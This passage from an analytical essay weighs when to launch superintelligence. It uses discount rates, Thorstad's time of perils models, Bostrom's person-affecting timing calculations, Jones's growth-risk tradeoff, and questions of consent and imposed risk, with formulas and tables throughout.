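| 3% | 0.003% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 42% |
| 0 | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |

At a discount rate of 3%, people should refuse a launch risk of even 1 in 10,000, because most of the lives they would save from asteroids come so late that they hardly count. At a rate of zero, people should accept a 99% chance of disaster, as in Damon Binder's model. The natural hazard is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from an ethical assumption about how much future lives count.

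The table applies only if the alternative to launching now is never to launch. When people can wait while AI becomes safer, the same assumptions give a best launch risk of

p* = δ/(δ + ρ + λ)

where λ is the rate of safety progress. Discounting makes this slightly lower than before. With a hazard of one in a million and λ at 10%, a discount rate of 3% lengthens the best wait by less than three years. Impatience usually favours speed, but here it favours delay, because the launch risk threatens people now and protection from asteroids mostly helps people much later. The calculation leaves out any improvement that AI would make to daily life, which impatient people would want sooner.

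The strongest objection to pure discounting is that it treats people unequally because of when they live. At 3% a year, one death today counts for as much as 3.3 million deaths in 500 years. By the same rule, people in 1526 should have cared more about one extra death in their own time than about three million in ours. Ord reports that moral philosophers broadly agree in rejecting pure discounting, as did the economists Arthur Pigou, Frank Ramsey and Roy Harrod. He also cites evidence that people, even if impatient for their own benefits, are roughly indifferent to when others, such as future generations, receive theirs.

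Defenders of discounting can appeal to special duties towards people close to us. Parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, and perhaps a generation may put itself and its grandchildren ahead of people living 100,000 years from now. This is a better defence than impatience alone, though it is hard to see why the duty should weaken by the same percentage every year. Defenders can also argue that, without any discount, morality might demand enormous sacrifices from the present generation for the sake of a much larger number of future people.

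A mathematical defence of discounting is that an endless future has infinite value without it, so no choice looks better than any other. Bostrom mentions a similar problem in a footnote, where he doubts that utilitarians can avoid some compromise once they consider infinitely many people. Ord answers that people can compare finite futures and see what happens as they get longer. He adds that discounting at a fixed rate doesn't solve the problem if value grows faster than the discount shrinks it.

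Discounting is also practical because it gives almost no weight to effects more than a century away, so nobody has to forecast them. Ord grants that forecasts of the very long run are unreliable, but objects that a heavy discount leaves out the very effects people are trying to study. Someone who can't predict what will happen in 3026 should admit that rather than claim that the people alive then matter less.

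The case for speeding up AI has to apply the same discount rate, ρ, to asteroids and to the risks of AI. A high ρ gives almost no weight to an asteroid strike a million years away. Setting ρ to zero gives that strike full weight, but it also gives full weight to everything that would be lost if AI ended humanity this century.

### If the danger never ends

The risk that humanity won't survive to enjoy a benefit acts much like a discount. In the formula above, ρ could instead stand for the yearly hazard from all the dangers that superintelligence wouldn't remove.

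Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses this effect to question the whole idea of astronomical stakes. His Simple Model, which he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

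Suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and change nothing afterwards. The gain is f × v, whatever r is. A higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future that survivors can expect, and the two effects cancel exactly. Abolishing all of this century's risk is therefore worth one century of value. That is a great deal by ordinary standards, but far less than Bostrom's trillions of lives per second.

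Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6. If every later century is equally dangerous, removing this century's natural risk of 1 in 10,000 would be worth 0.0006 of a century, or about three weeks of humanity's present life. Removing natural risk forever would be worth about four months, and cutting this century's AI risk by one percentage point would be worth six years. These values are much smaller than before, but reducing AI risk is still worth far more than eliminating natural risk.

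Thorstad then allows for future centuries being worth more than this one, for example because more people live in them. In the linear version of his model, the Nth century is N times as valuable as the present one, and in the quadratic version it is N² times as valuable. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
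|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 centuries | 0.5 centuries | 4.5 centuries |
| 2% | 0.1 centuries | 5 centuries | 495 centuries |
| 0.2% | 0.1 centuries | 50 centuries | 49,950 centuries |

Growth makes safety work more valuable, but that value is large only if the risk per century is low. People who think humanity is in great danger every century therefore can't also claim that reducing this century's danger is enormously valuable.

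They can do so if the danger ends. The time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that existential risk is high now but will become low if humanity gets through this period. If so, anyone who helps humanity through the perils also helps it reach a long, safe future. The value of that help depends on how soon the perils end and how low the risk then falls. These figures use Thorstad's formula with a 20% risk per century during the perils, and again show the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

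| Length of the time of perils | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 centuries | 200 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 centuries | 82 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 0.13 centuries | 3 centuries |

A later risk of 0.01% per century equals Ord's estimate for all natural risks, so it would apply to a future in which people have eliminated every risk they create themselves but done nothing to reduce the natural ones. They would probably have hundreds of thousands of years to build protection from eruptions and impacts.

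Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. His later paper *High risk, low reward* argues that believing existential risk is high threatens to undermine the claim that reducing it has astronomical value. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) argues that three common errors make reducing the risk look much more valuable than it is.

A constant high risk is hard to believe too. Humanity couldn't have survived 2,000 centuries with a 20% risk of extinction in each, so if the risk is that high now, it must have risen recently. If new technology raised it, better technology might lower it, but it might also stay high or go up and down, and we can't tell from history which will happen. One reason to expect a fall is that settlements far apart in space would be harder to destroy all at once than a single planet, though spreading out would help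 little against an AI that could follow people there.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. The reply also discusses the 0.1% yearly extinction risk that the economist Nicholas Stern used in his work on climate change, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of surviving 5,000 years at about 31%, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the lower figure is right. Over long periods, even a modest chance that the risk is low keeps the expected future large.

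People who want to speed up AI because of asteroids have usually taken a side in this debate without noticing. They expect superintelligence to make humanity safe for a very long time, which is a version of the time of perils hypothesis. If they are right, surviving the launch of superintelligence is worth an astronomical amount, and so is every reduction in the risk from it. But if the danger never ends, eliminating natural risk adds a few months to humanity's expected survival.

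### Very small chances and unforeseeable effects

Reasoning about enormous futures can lead to strange conclusions. On Bostrom's larger estimate, settling space one second earlier adds 10^29 lives. A scheme with a 1 in 10^20 chance of achieving this would be worth a billion lives in expectation, so it would be better than a sure way of saving a million people. Most people think there is a mistake in this reasoning, and some think that very small probabilities of vast benefits shouldn't decide what we do.

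One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. At one in a million per year, the natural risk from a 20-year delay is 1 in 50,000, so a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude it. The threshold would keep the AI risk that the delay might avoid, which is about 1.8 percentage points if the launch risk is 10% and safety progress is 1% a year. But it would also exclude the contribution of a single researcher whose work changes the AI risk by one in a million.

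Thresholds are hard to defend, though. The chance of a natural catastrophe is below the threshold for a single year but above it for a thousand years, so applying the threshold to each year separately would never justify protection.

The objection matters less when people compare haste with delay. Both choices put the same future at stake, so nobody has to weigh a tiny chance of something vast against a certain good. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) develops a decision theory from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of success, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. If the only possible outcomes are human survival and extinction, the option with the higher chance of survival dominates the other, however large the future is. The objection matters more when someone has to decide how much to spend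 on existential risk instead of on poverty or disease.

Another worry is that nobody can foresee the distant effects of their actions. Delaying superintelligence by ten years would change who is born, which companies and countries become powerful, and perhaps whether a war breaks out. Some of these changes could matter more than the safety research done in the meantime. Hurrying would have unforeseeable effects too. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, concludes that this ignorance weakens the case for faster progress, because people know so little about whether progress would also bring forward humanity's end.

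Most effects of an action may fade or get lost among others, but extinction is permanent. Ord gives three reasons why preventing it is a more reliable way to affect the distant future: a catastrophe could happen in our own time, nobody could recover from it, and people could prevent it by acting together. These reasons apply to asteroids as well as AI. To decide whether to hurry or delay AI, people have to judge whether ten more years would make its launch safer. That is difficult, but it doesn't require knowing what the world will be like in a million years.

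The claim that superintelligence would protect humanity from nature forever requires knowledge of the distant future. Someone who trusts no forecast beyond 300 years should count only 300 years of protection. Without that protection, if the risk of natural catastrophe is one in a million per year, humanity would lose about 0.015% of those years on average. That is therefore the greatest launch risk worth accepting now, if the only alternative is never to launch.

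## What people alive now stand to gain or lose

Roughly 62 million people die each year, most of them from disease and ageing. A one-in-a-million chance each year of a natural catastrophe killing all 8 billion people averages out to about 8,000 deaths a year. Ordinary deaths are therefore a much better reason than asteroids to speed up AI for the sake of people now alive, and the most developed recent case for speed is based on them.

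Bostrom made that case in February 2026, in the paper on optimal timing that also discusses Damon Binder's model. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. The impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future, so humanity's survival matters most. On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it would kill 8 billion people, nearly all of whom will die within a century anyway unless medicine improves greatly.

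Bostrom responds to the warning that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, with "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He thinks building it is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI often make. A patient with severe heart disease has only a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk adds up. An operation might give her many more years in better health, or it might kill her at once. Whether and when she should have it depends on how ill she is and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

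### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people now alive at 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a good launch, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, or about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a failed launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

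(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which means when the launch risk, p, is below about 97%.

The calculation shows only what would raise average life expectancy under these assumptions, and he doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed among people and gives the thousandth extra year the same weight as the first.

Most of the result comes from curing ageing. If superintelligence extended average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

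The calculation also assumes that a quick death is the worst possible outcome. Critics point out that whoever controls superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch gave people 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the limit would fall from 97% to about 49%.

### Why the answer differs so much from the asteroid case

People can also wait while AI becomes safer. Suppose that the launch risk falls by 10% a year. Another year of waiting gives the average person one more year of ordinary life, and the safer launch adds an average of 10% × p × 1,400 years. But the person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch, which costs an average of (1 − p) × 1,400/40 years. At a launch risk of 50%, waiting gains 71 years and loses 17.5, so it is worthwhile. At 10%, it gains 15 and loses 31.5, so launching is better. The gain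 and the loss are equal when

1 + 140p = 35(1 − p)

which gives a launch risk of about 19%.

If m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch and m₁ the yearly risk after it, the best launch risk is

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

The derivation in Bostrom's appendix leads to the same result. The formula also matches the one for a natural hazard that superintelligence only partly removes, with one person's death in place of humanity's extinction. For a natural hazard of one in a million per year, the best launch risk was 0.001%. Safety progress is just as fast in both cases, but the answers differ because the yearly danger of waiting is 1 in 40 here, which is 25,000 times as high. Adding the natural hazard to m₀ would raise the 19% by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so this case for speed does not depend on asteroids.

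However, the constant 1 in 40 annual risk of death in Bostrom's model is too high for the next few years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 1 in 130, and the rate among people now alive will rise only as they get older. At 1 in 130, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the launch risk is above about 6.5%. Someone who puts the launch risk at 10% should therefore launch immediately under the constant rate, but wait a few years under the actual one.

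### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions. This table gives his best waiting times when safety improves by 10% a year. Each column keeps the assumptions of the one before it.

| Launch risk today | Basic model | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good after launch | Declining value of extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
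| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

As in the asteroid case, discounting lengthens the wait. But it shortens the wait if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

The last column reflects caution about gambling with one's life. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics of how quickly extra years lose value. By that estimate, a person with 40 years left would take the coin toss if winning gave them more than about 102 years left to live. Many people would surely still refuse, so the estimate may understate their caution.

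None of these changes makes the launch very safe. In the last column, someone who starts from a 50% risk launches after 8.4 years, with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

The assumptions matter even more when safety improves slowly. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is zero in the basic model, 29 years with discounting and 4.4 years with all the changes.

The best time to launch also depends on Bostrom's assumption that safety research goes fastest just after a system is ready. In one of his scenarios, the system is ten years away and the risk from launching it falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months and 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. If the risk today is 50%, it falls to about 30% by the time the system is ready, 21% at the end of the 3.6 months and 16% a year later, which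 is the best time to launch. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause is 3.6 months. Both pauses end when a period of fast progress ends, so their length depends on guesses about how long those periods last.

In the same scenario, with a 50% risk today, people now alive would do better still if developers could have the system immediately instead of in ten years. The best pause is still 1.3 years, but the launch risk at the end of it is about 26% instead of 16%. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Saving ten years is worth ten extra percentage points of extinction risk only because so many people now alive would otherwise die in that time. Natural catastrophes would add about 0.001 percentage points of extinction risk over those ten years, one ten-thousandth of the ten extra points.

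Testing could make the pause more useful. Bostrom models tests that a dangerous system often fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. When they don't know the starting risk, testing in the ten-year scenario lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to about 2 and lowers the average launch risk from 15.7% to 14.8%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly. He adds that tests help little if the people in charge won't act on the results.

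He finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current leaders are only a few months ahead, if that, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably require an agreement.

### If medicine improves without superintelligence

The argument from ordinary death is weaker if people can slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines doctors becoming confident that they can cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then be no deadlier than waiting less than ten years is now, and most people alive today could expect to live to see a much safer launch.

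He also tests a larger change, in which the risk of death falls to its post-launch level as soon as a system is ready. If the system is ready today and the launch risk is 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years at his usual 3% discount rate. At a 1.5% rate, it is about 15 years.

Critics complain that Bostrom treats the possibility of anti-ageing treatments without superintelligence as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. A healthy 30-year-old has perhaps 50 years in which such treatments could appear. Bostrom answers that research on ageing has made slow progress so far, though weaker AI systems might speed it up. The case for superintelligence should count only the benefits that other measures would not provide, as it should for natural catastrophes, where those measures include telescopes and food reserves. But the evidence supports delay less strongly for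 ageing than for natural catastrophes, because nobody has yet slowed human ageing much.

### Whether wealth is worth the risk

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. Bostrom summarises *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in which the economist Charles Jones studies how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

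A simplified example shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. When people switch it off, consumption stays at the level it has reached. A year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in a year. People want to maximise their chance of survival multiplied by the value of a year of life afterwards.

| γ | Best time to run the AI | Total extinction risk | Largest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
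|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1.5 | 8 years | 8% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2% | 8% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life, so enough wealth can make up for almost any risk. When γ is higher, wealth can improve a year of life only up to a limit. At γ = 2, a year with unlimited wealth is worth only one sixth more than a year now. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise finds that people tolerate far less extinction risk once their risk aversion, which γ also measures, is greater than 1.

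If the AI in the example also doubled everyone's remaining life, the largest one-off risk worth taking at γ = 2 would rise from 14% to 57%. Jones similarly finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. Greater wealth can justify some risk, but the case for accepting a very high risk depends on medical advances that lengthen lives.

### People who do not exist yet

Suppose that in 1900 somebody had offered humanity a 5% chance of 1,400-year lives and a 95% chance of immediate extinction. By the now-or-never calculation, people with 40 years left should have accepted, because 5% of 1,400 years is an expected 70 years. If they had, almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born.

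This is why critics say that Bostrom's choice of ethical view largely determines his answer in advance. In 2003 he took the impersonal view and concluded that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Bostrom says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, but he thinks it may form part of a more plausible view, so he wants to know what follows from it.

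Giving even a little weight to humanity's future favors a much longer wait and a much lower risk. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. In the basic model, launching after 9.4 years, at a risk of about 19%, gives people now alive an average of 910 more years. If they gave up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%. Someone who valued humanity's future as much as 1,400 years of life for everyone now alive should refuse to launch today at any risk above about 11%. If they valued it ten times as much, the limit would be about 2%.

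People now alive also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers an old woman who would prefer a later, safer AI launch for her grandchildren's sake. He answers that young people love their parents and grandparents too, and may want an earlier launch for them, so these wishes roughly cancel out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this answer covers only people alive today. He also cares about later generations, and no matching wish for an earlier launch offsets his wish that they should exist.

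It is hard to say how many people share that wish, or how strongly. Defenders of Bostrom's approach point to falling birth rates, and to how much more governments spend on present voters than on the distant future. They also cite a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a plain question about human extinction didn't find it uniquely bad. But if everybody became infertile and still lived a long and happy life, most people would probably call this a terrible loss, although on the narrow person-affecting view it would hardly matter. People can care about humanity's survival, though less than about their own, and the calculations above show that they don't need to care very much for a delay to be worthwhile.

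### The old and the young

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. Replacing the average risk of death in his formula with each person's current risk can show how far apart their best dates are. The next table uses rough death rates for rich countries, assumes safety progress of 10% a year, and counts only the length of a person's own life.

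| Age | Risk of dying this year | Waiting another year is better if the launch risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 60 | 1% | 8% |
| 80 | 5% | 33% |

A healthy 20-year-old's risk of death is already as low as superintelligence would make it. She won't need its medicine for decades, so she loses almost nothing by waiting for a safer launch. An 80-year-old may not live to see a later launch. If launching today carried a 20% risk, it would be a good gamble for the 80-year-old but a bad one for the 20-year-old, and the same launch date has to apply to both.

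Many ethicists think benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this is a reason to launch AI earlier, because the old and the ill have less to lose and less time to wait. People in poor countries are younger on average but still have fewer years left than people in rich ones.

One reply is that an 80-year-old has already had a full life, while a failed launch would take nearly all of a child's. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and agrees that it would make the best launch date significantly later. He rejects it because he thinks old age's illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could end, are the main reason seventy years seem like enough. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that old people value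 their lives, but it doesn't show that an 80-year-old has as strong a claim to a second lifetime as a child has to a first.

The benefits might not reach everyone, either. If only one person in ten got the new medicine and the rest lived another 40 years as before, the average would still rise to 176 years, and the now-or-never limit would be 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

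### Who gets to decide

In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the patient decides whether to have the operation, but Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper contains nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He guesses, without survey data, that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

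In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom says that working out the consequences of a choice can help whoever makes it, but doesn't settle who should make it. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's demand. A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, even after showing that the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy.

Even majority consent may not be enough, since a majority of patients can't normally agree to surgery on the others. But societies do let majorities decide about dangers that nobody can avoid individually, such as those from nuclear power, and launching superintelligence would be such a danger. Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including those who would die before a cure arrived. They could reasonably ask for a vote too, and for a decision that could change as AI became safer. Unlike a launch that kills everyone,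 a decision to wait can be reversed later.

### Imposing a risk and failing to prevent one

The now-or-never calculation gives the same score to two different plans. One has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. The other is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Bostrom notes that the launch risk can be read as the expected share of people who die. Almost everybody would call the second plan mass murder. But on the impersonal view the first is worse, because it will probably leave nobody to rebuild.

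Bostrom answers that there may be good reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. That is plausible, but it relies on a moral difference between causing deaths and allowing them. The same difference counts against launching, because a developer who launches a system that kills people has killed them, while nobody has killed the people who die from an asteroid or old age.

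Suppose that a year of life lost because of a launch counts k times as much as a year that people merely fail to gain. Launching is then better than never launching when

(1 − p) × 1,360 > k × 40 × p

The 1,360 is the number of years a good launch adds. The limit is still 97% if k is 1, but it falls to 77% if k is 10, 25% if k is 100 and about 3% if k is 1,000. Even a strong objection to causing deaths therefore allows some risk, because the possible gain is so large.

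The argument from natural catastrophes offers no such gain to offset the objection. With a launch risk of 10% and safety progress of 1% a year, launching a year sooner adds about 1,100 times as much AI risk as the natural risk it removes. If imposed risks count ten times as much as natural ones, the ratio is about 11,000.

Utilitarians reject the distinction, since the victims die either way. Others accept it but allow exceptions. Surgeons impose risks on patients who agree to them, and governments run vaccination programmes that harm a few people but make nearly everyone safer. A launch might be justified in the same way if it improved the prospects of everyone it put at risk. It might do so even at a fairly high risk if the alternative were never to launch, but launching at a 10% risk makes most young people's prospects worse than waiting a few years would.

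The distinction also complicates the case for a ban. A government that stops a developer from launching blocks treatments that might have saved people, and most people think it is worse to stop an ambulance than to decline to drive one. But if the ambulance had a one in ten chance of killing everyone in the town, the police could reasonably hold it until someone repaired it, even though the patient inside might die in the meantime.
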